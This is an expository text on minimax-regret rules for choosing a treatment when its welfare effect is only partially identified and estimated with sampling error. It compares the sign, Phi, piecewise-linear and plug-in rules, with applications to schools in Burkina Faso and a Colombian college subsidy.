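In the earlier example with two features, suppose that the true index is x₁ + 2x₂², which rises as x₂ moves away from zero in either direction. The index is positive at (1, 1) and (1, −2), as in the data. A researcher who assumes x₁ + b x₂ still finds that b lies in [−1, 0.5] and puts (−1, 1) in class 0, but the true index there is 1, so it belongs in class 1. If both errors are equally bad, this mistake causes twice the expected regret of a coin toss, and a larger sample would only make the researcher more certain of the wrong class.

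Data at (−1, 1) would reveal the problem. A positive sign there requires b to be at least 1, which contradicts the limit of 0.5, so the linear programs have no solution. But a wrong model doesn't always produce a contradiction, and the researcher is least likely to find one when the data cover few combinations of features.

A more flexible index reduces the risk but leaves more cases in doubt. Suppose the researcher uses x₁ + b x₂ + c x₂² and lets c, like b, lie between −5 and 5. The case (2, 1) stays in class 1 because its index is always 1 higher than the index at (1, 1), which is known from the data to be positive. The interval for (−1, 1) becomes [−2, 9], so the researcher now tosses a coin instead of confidently choosing the wrong class.

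## What changes when the interval is estimated with error

Horowitz and Lee's plug-in rule treats an estimated interval as if it were exact. In 2012, Jörg Stoye worked out how to account for sampling error in a choice between two treatments. The minimax-regret rule then depends on how k, half the width of the identified interval, compares with the standard error σ. If k is small enough relative to σ, the rule involves no randomisation.

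### One estimate and a margin of k

Qiu and Stoye restate the problem in its simplest form. A study produces one estimate, Y, which is normally distributed with mean μ and standard error σ. A study of unlimited size would give μ. The true welfare contrast t may differ from μ by up to k, so the identified interval is [μ − k, μ + k]. The decision-maker knows k and σ but not μ or t.

For example, a trial might estimate a drug's effect among volunteers, while a health agency wants to know its effect among all patients. The agency might assume that the two effects differ by at most 2 recoveries per 100, so k is 2. Qiu and Stoye mention two similar cases, an experiment in a different place and a research method that may be biased.

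The agency chooses a plan before it sees the estimate. The plan sets the probability that the agency will adopt the drug for every possible value of Y. Expected regret is now an average over repeated samples as well as over any random draw, so it depends on how often the estimate would mislead the agency.

Opocher points out that the resulting guarantee applies to the plan, not to the recommendation it produces. A plan with a low maximum expected regret can still produce a bad recommendation from the one sample the agency draws.

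### When to follow the sign of the estimate

The simplest plan is the *sign rule*, which adopts the drug if Y is positive and rejects it otherwise. Suppose that the drug is in fact better. Whatever μ is, the worst contrast for the agency is then the upper end of the interval, μ + k, and the agency makes a mistake if Y is negative. The expected regret is

(μ + k) × Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, so that Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. States in which the drug is worse are mirror images of these and give the same values.

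Raising μ makes a mistake more costly but less likely. At μ = 0 a negative estimate is as likely as a positive one, and the expected regret is k/2. The slope of expected regret at that point is

1/2 − k/(σ√(2π)).

The 1/2 is there because the loss from a mistake grows, and the mistake happens half the time. The other term is the fall in the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the loss k. The two terms cancel when k = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ.

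If k is below 1.25σ, the slope is positive, so the worst state has μ above zero. With σ = 1 and k = 1, the worst μ is about 0.13, the contrast is 1.13 and the expected regret is about 0.51. The mirror-image state, with μ = −0.13 and a contrast of −1.13, has the same expected regret.

These two states show that the sign rule is optimal. Suppose each has probability one half. A positive estimate then makes the first state more likely and a negative estimate makes the second more likely, so following the sign of Y minimises average regret, at 0.51. A plan's largest expected regret is at least as high as its average, so no plan can have a largest expected regret below 0.51, and the sign rule's is 0.51.

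The agency therefore never randomises when k is below the cut-off, even if the estimated interval contains zero. With k = 1 and Y = 0.2, for example, the estimated interval runs from −0.8 to 1.2, and the agency adopts the drug for everyone, as it would if k were zero. It does not need to randomise because sampling error already makes its choice unpredictable. In any one state, some samples lead it to adopt the drug and others to reject it, much as a random-number generator would.

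If k is above 1.25σ, the slope is negative, and the sign rule does worst when μ is below zero. The estimate is then usually negative and the agency rejects the drug, although the true contrast could still be positive. With σ = 1 and k = 2, the worst μ is about −0.33. The agency rejects the drug in 63% of samples and loses 1.67 each time, so the expected regret is 1.05, compared with k/2 = 1 at μ = 0. A more precise study makes the problem worse, because when σ is close to zero and μ is just below zero, the agency almost always rejects a drug that may have a benefit of nearly k.

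A study doesn't need to be very large to exceed the cut-off. In the earlier trial, where 60% of the patients researchers could follow recovered, k is half the share who went missing. If the status-quo rate and the missing share are known, the sign rule is optimal with 1,000 patients only if fewer than about 4% go missing, and with 100,000 patients only if fewer than about 0.4% do. If 20% go missing, as in that trial, the sign rule is optimal only with about 30 patients or fewer.

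### A smoother response

Above the cut-off, every plan has a largest expected regret of at least k/2. When μ is zero, the estimate has the same distribution whether the contrast is k or −k, so it doesn't help the agency tell the two apart. The agency then does no better than if it knew only that the interval is [−k, k], in which case its largest expected regret is at least k/2.

To achieve k/2, a plan must adopt the drug half the time when μ is zero and must do no worse than k/2 in any other state. The sign rule meets the first requirement but not the second, because its expected regret rises as μ falls below zero. The agency needs a plan that responds more gradually to the estimate. Stoye's solution is to adopt the drug with probability

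Φ(Y/s), where s² = 2k²/π − σ².

An agency can follow this *Φ rule* by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to the estimate, then adopting the drug if the sum is positive. The sum has a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), which equals k√(2/π), the standard error at which k would be at the cut-off. Expected regret then has zero slope at μ = 0 and falls as μ moves away in either direction, so its maximum is k/2.

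If σ = 1, k = 2 and Y = 1, then s² = 8/π − 1 ≈ 1.55 and s ≈ 1.24. The agency adopts the drug with probability Φ(1/1.24) ≈ 0.79, or gives it to 79% of patients.

The switch from one rule to the other is gradual. Just above the cut-off, s is close to zero and the Φ rule is almost the same as the sign rule. With σ = 1 and Y = 1, the probability of adoption is 0.94 if k is 1.5, 0.79 if k is 2 and 0.55 if k is 10. (Other plans also achieve k/2, including one whose probability rises in a straight line.)

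The cut-off depends on measuring a plan by its average regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) instead averages the square of regret, so a regret of 10 in one sample out of ten counts for more than a regret of 1 in every sample. The optimal plan then always gives each treatment to some people, however narrow the identified interval is. The fraction is a logistic function of the estimate divided by its standard error, multiplied by a factor calculated numerically. This is a reason to split a population but not to toss one coin for everybody, because the coin would still leave the agency with either no regret or the full regret.

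### Several estimates at once

Policymakers often have more than one estimate. Kohei Yata extended Stoye's solution to any number of normally distributed estimates, provided that the set of possible states is convex and symmetric about zero. Convexity means that any weighted average of two possible states is also possible, and symmetry means that reversing every sign in a possible state gives another possible state.

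Suppose the estimates are scaled so that they all have the same standard error σ. Let ε (epsilon) measure how far their means are from zero, and let ω(ε) be the largest contrast consistent with means no further from zero than that. A larger ε allows a larger contrast but makes a mistake less likely, so Nature picks the ε that maximises

ω(ε) × Φ(−ε/σ).

With a single estimate, ω(ε) is k + ε, which gives the earlier formula. In general, ω(0) is half the width of the identified interval when every estimate has mean zero. Randomising is necessary if ω(0) divided by the slope of ω at ε = 0 is more than 1.25σ.

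Solving Nature's problem also gives the weight for each estimate. The agency can therefore reduce its data to one weighted sum and apply the sign rule or the Φ rule to it. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that researchers can approximate the weights by solving a series of manageable optimisation problems.

The Φ rule can, surprisingly, give no weight to the more precise of two estimates. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policymaker who has estimates of a policy's effect in two other countries and assumes that the effect changes by at most 2.5 for each unit of difference between countries. Country 1 is 7.5 units away and its estimate has a standard error of 3.9. Country 2 is 7.9 units away and its estimate has a standard error of 2.4. The effect at home could therefore differ from the effect in country 1 by up to 18.75, well above the cut-off of about 4.9. Above the cut-off, the Φ rule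 uses only the nearest country, so it ignores country 2 even though that country is almost as similar.

This happens because the true effect is zero in both countries in the worst state. In that state, country 1 limits the effect at home to 18.75 and country 2 limits it only to 19.75, so country 2 adds nothing. If the two countries were equally similar to the home country, the rule would weight independent estimates by their precision, so a small change in measured distance can raise country 2's weight from 0% to 73%. When k is below the cut-off, the weights are less extreme. More distant countries get less weight, and only those beyond a certain distance get none.

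### Schools in Burkina Faso

Yata applied the theory to a programme that built primary schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso. The education ministry had scored 293 villages and selected the top half in each department, a local administrative area. Yata asked whether to lower the cutoff so that the highest-scoring 20% of the unselected villages would also get a school.

The data covered 23,282 children in 287 villages. About 49% of children in the selected villages were enrolled, compared with 26% in the others. A new school cost $4,758 per village. Yata treated the extension as worthwhile if each additional pupil cost no more than $83.77, the figure for a school-building programme in Indonesia. To meet that threshold, the new schools would have to raise enrolment by about 13.7 percentage points.

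The difference between 49% and 26% can't settle this, because the ministry did not choose the villages at random. None of the villages just below the cutoff had a new school, so the data show only their enrolment without one. To limit what their enrolment could be with one, Yata assumed that enrolment, with or without a school, changes by at most C for each point of the score.

Unless C is very small, the rule compares enrolment in the selected village nearest the cutoff with average enrolment in the villages that would gain a school, after allowing for the required increase. It does not use data from the other villages. In this case, k is C times the average difference in score between the villages that would gain a school and that selected village. As in the problem with one estimate, the rule randomises if k is more than 1.25 times the standard error of the comparison.

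A larger extension would reach villages further below the cutoff, which raises k. Yata repeated the analysis for extensions to 10% and 30% of the villages that had missed out and found that the rule starts to randomise at a lower C when the extension is larger.

The data can't determine C, because they include no village above the cutoff without a programme school and no village below it with one. At most, they provide a lower bound on C. Yata therefore recommends calculating the rule for a range of plausible values of C.

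### What happens in large samples

These results assume that the estimates are exactly normal, which rarely holds in practice. Econometricians usually justify such an assumption with asymptotic theory, which shows that a problem with real data increasingly resembles a simpler one as the sample size n grows. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, explain why the ordinary version of this theory doesn't work here and propose another.

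In the ordinary version, k stays fixed while the standard error falls in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose k is 2 and the standard error is 1 with 100 observations. The standard error falls to 0.1 with 10,000 observations and to 0.01 with a million, so k goes from 2 to 20 to 200 times the standard error. In the limit there is no sampling error, and the best rule is the population formula U/(U + |L|). That rule is correct with unlimited data, but it doesn't help someone with 100 observations who has to weigh sampling error against the uncertainty from partial identification.

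The ordinary theory also doesn't distinguish good rules from bad ones. If a researcher replaces μ in the population formula with any estimate that converges to it, however inefficient, the largest expected regret converges to the same limit.

Montiel Olea and colleagues instead imagine a series of problems in which k also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the example, k is 2 with 100 observations and 0.2 with 10,000, so it is always twice the standard error. The limit is the normal problem that Stoye solved, with both kinds of uncertainty still present. They borrow the idea of a shrinking interval from Timothy Armstrong and Michal Kolesár.

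The series of problems is only a way of finding a good approximation for the sample at hand. It does not imply that a real identified interval shrinks as more people join a study. In practice, a researcher puts the actual k and the estimated standard error into the rule. The proof covers data from models with a finite number of parameters, and more flexible models remain for later work.

The approximation also has to be centred on a particular value of μ. When the data identify the contrast, researchers usually choose the point where it is zero, because the choice is hardest there. Under partial identification, many values of μ are consistent with a contrast of zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues choose the one that maximises U|L|/(U + |L|), the minimax regret when the interval is known. For intervals of the form [μ − k, μ + k], this is μ = 0.

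This choice allows the analysis to cover asymmetric intervals. Suppose the hardest interval, in the units of the limit problem, runs from −1 to 3. If partial identification is the more serious problem, the optimal rule randomises. At the hardest point, its probability of picking action 1 averages 3/4 over repeated samples, and its largest expected regret is 3/4. Both figures are the same as for a decision-maker who knows the interval is [−1, 3]. If sampling error is the more serious problem, the optimal rule picks action 1 with certainty when the estimate is above a threshold, which is generally not zero.

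One application, based on work by Kang and Vasserman, is a tax that would pay for a public benefit of known value. The government can estimate how much people would buy at the new price. The loss to consumers also depends on how much they would buy at prices between the current and new ones, which nobody has observed. Suppose the government assumes that the slope of the demand curve is always between half and twice its average over that range. If the rule randomises, its average probability of adopting the tax at the hardest point is then about 0.59.

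Another application is a trial with two treatments in which some outcomes are missing or unusable and the rest are successes or failures. In this case, k is the average of the shares missing in the two groups. If 10% of outcomes are missing in one group and 6% in the other, k is 8 percentage points. The theory applies directly if the researcher knows the two shares in advance. If the researcher has to estimate them, the hardest case is a trial with no recorded outcomes, which the main theorems don't cover. Montiel Olea and colleagues use a modified version of the theory for that case.

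### Plugging estimated bounds into the population formula

A plug-in rule like Horowitz and Lee's is simpler. Here it applies the population formula to the estimated interval [Y − k, Y + k]. With k = 2 and Y = 1, this interval is [−1, 3], so the rule adopts the drug with probability 0.75. The Φ rule gives 0.79 if σ = 1. The table compares the largest expected regret of the sign and plug-in rules with the lowest that any rule can achieve, also for σ = 1.

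| k | Sign rule | Plug-in rule | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 7.94 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The plug-in rule is never optimal here, but in these examples its largest expected regret is within 3% of the lowest possible. At k = 2 the difference is less than 0.1%. The sign rule is optimal for small k, but its largest expected regret approaches twice the lowest possible as k grows. So with one estimate and a known k, using the plug-in rule when k is small raises the largest expected regret much less than using the sign rule when k is large.

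In very large samples there is a good argument for preferring the plug-in rule to the Φ rule. Suppose σ is practically zero and the data show that the identified interval runs from 0 to 2k. The drug can't be worse than the status quo, so the agency should adopt it for everyone. The plug-in rule does so, but the Φ rule adopts it with a probability of only about 0.89, which creates avoidable expected regret of up to 0.21k. The Φ rule is still minimax-regret optimal, because the criterion depends only on the largest expected regret across all states, which is k/2 and occurs when μ is zero.

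In the 2025 paper, Montiel Olea and colleagues doubt that the Φ rule's failure to converge to the population formula is a defect, because what a rule should converge to depends on how one sets up the limit. But an agency that already knows the interval has little reason to accept a loss it could avoid. Opocher makes a related point about minimax rules in general. The data may rule out the state that made a plan optimal, and one could then look for the worst case only among the states that remain plausible.

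Montiel Olea and colleagues (2026) recommend the plug-in rule when the sample is so large that sampling error hardly matters compared with partial identification. They intend their own rules for cases where the two are similarly important. When the data are scarce and k is tiny, their rules reduce to following the estimate as if the contrast were identified.

The choice of rule matters more when several estimates limit the same payoff. In the example with two countries, suppose the estimated effect is 5 in country 1 and −10 in country 2. Country 1 alone would put the effect at home between −13.75 and 23.75, and country 2 reduces the upper limit to 9.75. The plug-in rule uses both countries and adopts the policy with probability 0.41. The Φ rule uses only country 1 and adopts it with probability 0.64. The plug-in rule seems more reasonable in this case, because country 2 lowers the upper limit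 by 14, which is several times either standard error.

With noisier estimates, the plug-in rule makes the interval too narrow on average. It uses the lowest of several estimated upper limits, which sampling error tends to have pushed down, and the highest of several estimated lower limits, which sampling error tends to have pushed up. The estimated lower limit can even exceed the upper one. A rule that accounts for sampling error from the start avoids this.

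In *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide guard against the worst case only for the part of the payoff that the data can't reveal, and average over the possible values of the part that the data can. A single unfavourable value of μ therefore can't determine the whole rule. However, they have to change the loss function, whereas the theory with a shrinking interval keeps the original one but requires researchers to choose a particular μ to focus on.

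In a real application, the choice of k may matter more than the choice of rule. Qiu and Stoye consider a Colombian programme that subsidised college for students from poorer families who scored above a threshold on a test. They ask whether the government should raise the threshold by 8, 32 or 38 points, increases based on changes it later made. Each subsidy cost $12,234, and they value each additional student who attends college at $59,744. Data on students at the edge of eligibility suggest that raising the threshold would lose about $6,350 for each student excluded, with a standard error of about $1,100.

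The students whom the government would exclude score somewhat higher than those at the threshold, so the subsidy may affect them differently. Qiu and Stoye assume that the subsidy's effect on the probability of attending college changes by at most C per point of the score. The table gives the probability of raising the threshold under the Φ rule and the plug-in rule, calculated from their estimates.

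| Increase in threshold | C | k | Φ rule | Plug-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 points | 0.005 | $3,604 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 32 points | 0.010 | $7,208 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 32 points | 0.015 | $10,811 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 38 points | 0.005 | $4,079 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 38 points | 0.010 | $8,158 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 38 points | 0.015 | $12,237 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

For an increase of 8 points, both rules give a probability of 0.001 or less for every C in the table. The piecewise-linear rule that Qiu and Stoye use gives almost the same results as the plug-in rule, because k is several times the standard error wherever the probability is above zero.

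The probabilities under the two rules never differ by more than 0.07 in the table, whereas tripling C raises the probability by more than 0.2 under either rule. Qiu and Stoye admit that their values of C are ad hoc, although even the smallest is above their rough estimate from the data. An analyst in this position would do better to spend time justifying C than choosing between the rules.

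## Choosing among many minimax-regret rules

When k is above 1.25σ, infinitely many rules minimise an agency's largest expected regret. The Φ rule is one of them, but others can recommend a different fraction for the same estimate, so minimax regret alone doesn't determine which fraction to choose. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea and colleagues, accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* in January 2026) proves this and proposes a way to choose among the rules.

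### Every rule is admissible

Decision theorists usually begin by discarding *inadmissible* rules. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule has at least as high an expected payoff in every state and a higher one in at least one. This test eliminates many rules when the data identify the contrast. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved in 1956 that, with one normally distributed estimate, it leaves only rules that adopt the drug when the estimate is above some threshold, which excludes every rule that randomises.

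Under partial identification, the admissibility test eliminates no rules in the setting Montiel Olea and colleagues study, where estimates are normally distributed and zero lies strictly inside the identified interval for a range of values of μ. In one of their examples, a government knows a programme's effect on people who joined because of an incentive, and is considering a stronger incentive that would draw in others. Even a plan to go ahead when the estimated effect is very negative is admissible.

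To see why, suppose that rule B is at least as good as rule A in every state. For any μ whose interval contains zero, the estimates have the same distribution whether the contrast is positive or negative, so each rule adopts the drug equally often in both cases. B must adopt it at least as often as A when the contrast is positive and at most as often when it is negative, so the two rules adopt it equally often. This holds for a whole range of values of μ. Normal distributions have a property called *completeness*, which implies that two rules that adopt the drug equally often at every μ in such a range must agree for practically every estimate. So B is the same rule as A, and can't be better.

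Suppose σ is 1, k is 2 and an agency that always tosses a fair coin considers following the sign of the estimate whenever it is above 100 or below −100. If μ is 0.1 and the true contrast is −1.9, an estimate above 100 is more likely than one below −100, so the change would make the agency adopt a harmful drug very slightly more often. This difference is enough to make the coin admissible, even though it is far too small to matter in practice and following such extreme estimates seems better.

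The result depends on the distribution of the sampling error. If the error were uniform between −1 and 1 and k were 1, μ would have to be above 1 whenever the estimate was above 2, so the drug would certainly be better. Always tossing a coin would then be inadmissible, because the agency could choose the drug when the estimate is above 2, decide against it when the estimate is below −2, and toss a coin otherwise. The proof covers many common distributions besides the normal, but it fails if one adds even a small uniform error to a normal one.

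Admissibility is therefore not a reason to choose a rule here. It does mean that no other rule dominates the unusual proposals in this literature, such as the one by Christensen and colleagues, who change the loss function.

### Why there are infinitely many optimal rules

Let A(μ) be the probability that the agency adopts the drug, averaged over the estimates it might get when their mean is μ. If the contrast is at the upper end of its interval, expected regret is

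(μ + k)(1 − A(μ)).

Above the cut-off, an optimal rule adopts the drug half the time when μ is zero. Its expected regret there is k/2, the lowest maximum any rule can achieve, so expected regret must peak at μ = 0 and have a slope of zero. That slope is 1/2 − kA′(0), so the average probability of adoption must rise with μ at a rate of 1/(2k) at that point.

Many rules meet this condition. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose one that is piecewise linear. The probability of adoption is

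- 0 if Y is below −r,
- (Y + r)/(2r) if Y is between −r and r,
- 1 if Y is above r.

Between −r and r the probability rises at a rate of 1/(2r). When μ is zero, the estimate falls in that range with probability 1 − 2Φ(−r/σ), so the average rises at a rate of (1 − 2Φ(−r/σ))/(2r). Setting this equal to 1/(2k) gives

r = k(1 − 2Φ(−r/σ)),

which has exactly one positive solution when k is above the cut-off. (In the paper's Proposition 1 the second minus sign is missing, which would leave no positive solution, but the proofs have it.) Montiel Olea and colleagues also check that expected regret falls on both sides of μ = 0, so k/2 is the highest value anywhere.

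If σ is 1 and k is 2, r is about 1.88. An estimate of 1 gives a probability of 2.88/3.76, or about 0.77, compared with 0.79 under the Φ rule. The plug-in rule has the same form with k in place of r, which gives 0.75. Its slope is slightly too shallow, so its maximum regret is only slightly above the minimax value.

Any weighted average of two optimal rules is also optimal, so two optimal rules are enough to produce infinitely many. For example, if the agency averages the probabilities from the Φ rule and the piecewise-linear rule, its expected regret in every state is the average of the two rules' expected regrets. Neither of those is ever above k/2, so their average isn't either.

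All these rules randomise for some estimates. Any optimal rule must randomise if it uses only the optimal weighted sum of the estimates and never becomes less likely to adopt the drug as that sum rises. Without randomising, such a rule could only adopt the drug when the sum passes a fixed threshold. The threshold would have to be zero for the agency to adopt the drug half the time when μ is zero. That is the sign rule, and its largest expected regret is above k/2 when k is above the cut-off. Without these restrictions on the rule, an agency could avoid randomising by using the estimate's last decimal place to imitate a coin toss.

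If the agency cares only about minimax regret, it is indifferent between the optimal rules, so having several does no harm. But it would be awkward to tell a minister that the same criterion supports treating either 90% of the population or all of it. In the earlier two-country example, an estimate of 18.75 from the nearest country leads to treating 90% under the Φ rule and 100% under the piecewise-linear rule.

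### The rule that randomises least

Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the optimal rule that randomises over the narrowest range of estimates, because many policymakers dislike giving a policy to only part of a population. This resembles hypothesis testing, where statisticians first limit the false-positive rate and then look for the most powerful test.

The comparison covers rules with three properties. The probabilities at Y and −Y add up to one, the probability never falls as the estimate rises, and its slope never increases as the estimate moves away from zero. The Φ rule and the piecewise-linear rule both have these properties. Among the optimal rules in this class, the piecewise-linear rule randomises least, and every other one randomises over a wider range that includes −r to r.

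An agency can follow any rule in the class by drawing a random threshold and adopting the drug if the estimate is above it. The threshold is normally distributed under the Φ rule and uniform between −r and r under the piecewise-linear rule. A′(0) is the average height, at the threshold, of the estimate's bell curve when μ is zero. For the rule to be optimal, this average must be 1/(2k). When k is above the cut-off, 1/(2k) is lower than the curve's peak, so some thresholds must be away from zero, where the curve is lower. But in this class, a threshold far from zero can't be more likely than one close to it. Within a given range, the uniform distribution spreads the thresholds out as much as this allows, so it needs the narrowest range to bring the average down to 1/(2k). With a narrower range, the average would be too high, and expected regret would exceed k/2 for some μ just below zero.

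With σ = 1 and k = 2, the piecewise-linear rule randomises in 94% of samples if μ is zero, but in 13% if μ is 3. The Φ rule always randomises, although its probability of giving the drug is close to 0 or 1 for extreme estimates. The piecewise-linear rule also avoids the Φ rule's odd behaviour in very large samples. As σ approaches zero, r approaches k and the piecewise-linear rule becomes the population formula, so an agency that learned the interval was 0 to 2k would give everyone the drug.

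Because r is less than k, the agency sometimes adopts the drug outright even though the estimated interval contains zero. With k = 2, this happens only for estimates between 1.88 and 2. With k = 1.5, r is 1.08, so it happens for estimates between 1.08 and 1.5.

The rule that randomises over the narrowest range need not have the lowest cost of randomising. In an appendix to the 2025 preprint, Montiel Olea and colleagues add a fixed cost whenever the agency splits the population. They show that the piecewise-linear rule remains the best among the optimal rules in their class and the threshold rules if the cost is small enough. Under their formula, the limit is about 0.05 for σ = 1 and k = 2, where the minimax regret is 1. In the two-country example, the limit is about 3.1 and the minimax regret is 9.4. Above the limit, the agency would do better with the sign rule. An agency that objects to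 splitting the population but not to drawing lots could avoid the cost by making one draw for everybody.

### Profiled regret

Two rules with the same largest expected regret can behave very differently in most states. *Profiled regret* gives more detail by holding μ fixed and taking the largest expected regret over the contrasts that are possible at that μ. The table shows profiled regret for σ = 1 and k = 2, and the figures are the same for negative values of μ.

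| μ | Always toss a fair coin | Sign rule | Φ rule | Piecewise-linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Always tossing a fair coin, whatever the data, gives the same profiled regret as the two optimal rules when μ is zero and higher profiled regret everywhere else, so both rules dominate it by this measure. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a similar result for problems with several estimates, as long as the interval never lies closer to zero than it does when all the estimates have mean zero.

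The coin is nevertheless admissible, because admissibility compares rules state by state. If μ is 1 and the true contrast is −1, the coin has an expected regret of 0.5 and the piecewise-linear rule has 0.74, since the data favour the wrong choice. If μ is 1 and the contrast is 3, the coin has 1.50 and the piecewise-linear rule has 0.78. Profiled regret uses only the larger value for each rule, so it ignores the coin's advantage when the contrast is −1.

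This way of comparing rules suits someone who has a prior for μ but not for the contrast once μ is known. They would average profiled regret over the prior, and would choose the coin only if the prior put all its weight on μ = 0.

Profiled regret also gives a reason to prefer the piecewise-linear rule to the Φ rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that the piecewise-linear rule has lower profiled regret at every μ except zero for a wide range of values of k and σ, including those in the table. For any other values above the cut-off, they prove this only when μ is far enough from zero. The sign rule has even lower profiled regret when μ is 2 or more, but its maximum regret is higher. With several estimates, the comparison also depends on which quantities one holds fixed, and Montiel Olea and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher.

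### Pooling trials from other countries

Takuya Ishihara and Toru Kitagawa studied how a policymaker should combine trials from other countries when the policy's effect may differ between countries. As in the earlier example, suppose it changes by at most C for each unit of difference. When C times the distance to the nearest country is below 1.25 times that country's standard error, there is only one minimax-regret rule. It adopts the policy if a weighted sum of the estimates is positive, and the weight on country i is proportional to

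max(m − C dᵢ, 0) / σᵢ²,

where dᵢ is the country's distance from home and σᵢ its standard error. Here m is the effect at home in the worst state. In that state the effect falls by C for each unit of distance until it reaches zero. A country where the effect is zero tells the policymaker nothing about its sign at home, so it gets no weight.

The table applies the formula to the earlier example, where country 1 is slightly nearer than country 2 and the estimates are again 5 in country 1 and −10 in country 2. In the last row, C is high enough that the optimal rules randomise, and the choice shown comes from the piecewise-linear rule.

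| C | Weight on country 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | Reject |
| 0.25 | 67% | Reject |
| 0.5 | 16% | Adopt |
| 0.6 | 0% | Adopt |
| 2.5 | 0% | Adopt for 63% |

The policymaker goes from rejecting the policy to adopting it as C rises from 0.25 to 0.5, although neither estimate has changed. Adopting it at C = 0.5 is hard to defend, because Country 2 has the more precise estimate, which on its own would put the effect at home between −13.95 and −6.05. The rule gives that estimate little weight because it guards against a state in which both countries' effects are close to zero, even though estimates as far apart as 5 and −10 would be surprising in that state.

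Choosing the piecewise-linear rule over the Φ rule doesn't help with this problem. When C is high enough for the two rules to differ, both use only the nearest country. With C = 2.5 and these estimates, the rules adopt the policy for 63% and 64% of the population.

### How much omitted-variable bias to tolerate

Suppose a policymaker compares people who took part in a programme with people who did not, and adjusts for factors such as age and income. If other factors, such as motivation, affect both participation and the outcome, the estimate is biased even in an unlimited sample. Diegert, Masten and Poirier showed in 2022 how to limit this bias. The true effect is within k of the value that an unlimited sample would give, where

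k = √[ V × s²R² / (1 − R² − s²) ].

R² is the share of the variance in participation that the observed factors explain. V is the outcome variance that participation and the observed factors don't explain, divided by the participation variance that the observed factors don't explain. The researcher chooses s, which measures how strongly unobserved factors affect participation relative to observed ones. When s² reaches 1 − R², there is no limit to the bias.

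The usual *breakdown point* is the smallest bias that could reverse the sign of the estimated effect. For a positive estimate Y, this is simply k = Y. Montiel Olea and colleagues instead ask how large k can be before the policymaker should stop adopting the programme for everyone. Under the piecewise-linear rule, that happens when r reaches Y, which gives a breakdown point of

k = Y / (1 − 2Φ(−Y/σ)).

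| Estimate (σ = 1) | Bias that could reverse the sign | Breakdown point, piecewise-linear rule | Breakdown point, Φ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.01 | 1.25 |

For an estimate of 1, the policymaker can tolerate a bias of 1.46 before splitting the population. If V is 100 and R² is 0.2, this raises the permitted strength of the unobserved factors, s, from about 0.20 to 0.28. The Φ rule has the same breakdown point for every estimate, because it always randomises when k is above the cut-off. Under this rule, the policymaker would split the population for an estimate of 3 and a k of 2, even though the estimated interval runs from 1 to 5.

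The decision-theoretic breakdown point should not replace the usual one in a research paper, because it doesn't measure how robust a finding is. An estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 1 is very weak evidence that a programme works, and a bias of 0.2 would be enough to reverse the estimate's sign. Yet the policymaker can adopt the programme outright with a k as high as 1.26, because sampling error already makes the choice unpredictable.

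### Raising the threshold for a subsidy

Qiu and Stoye apply the piecewise-linear rule to the Colombian college subsidy, where C limits how much the effect on college attendance can change per point of the test score. Their table gives these probabilities of raising the threshold.

| Increase in threshold | C = 0.005 | C = 0.010 | C = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 points | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
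| 38 points | 0 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

(Qiu and Stoye label the middle column for 32 points "0.15", but its k is twice the k for 0.005, so the label should be 0.01.)

Five of the nine entries are zero. In each case, the whole estimated interval is below zero, so the government would keep the existing threshold without a lottery. The largest entry is 0.24.

The government can use the breakdown point instead of settling on one value of C. It should keep the threshold with certainty as long as C is below about 0.033 for an increase of 8 points, 0.0088 for 32 points and 0.0078 for 38 points. The case against a small increase therefore holds for a much wider range of C than the case against a large one. An official who is confident that the effect changes by less than 0.75 percentage points per point of the score can reject all three increases.

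Qiu and Stoye describe two of their assumptions as leaps of faith. They treat the distribution of students' scores and family wealth as known, and the estimate as exactly normal with a known variance. They also restrict how the effect varies with the test score but not with wealth. If the effect varies smoothly with wealth too, the true interval may be narrower than the one they use. In that case, the rule minimises an upper bound on the largest expected regret, and that bound may be higher than the true value.

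### Squaring the regret

The choice among optimal rules looks different if the agency minimises the average square of its regret. For this criterion, Toru Kitagawa, Sokbae Lee and Chen Qiu show in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* that the optimal share of patients who get the drug is

1 / (1 + e^(−2aY/σ)),

where a is a number that depends on k/σ. The formula gives a share strictly between 0 and 1 for every estimate and every k, including k = 0.

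It comes from a game against Nature with two equally likely states. In one, μ is aσ and the contrast is aσ + k. In the other, both have the opposite sign. After seeing the estimate, a Bayesian would put some probability q on the state in which the drug is better. If the contrast has size t, giving the drug to a share p results in a regret of t(1 − p) in that state and tp in the other. The expected square is therefore

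t²[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²],

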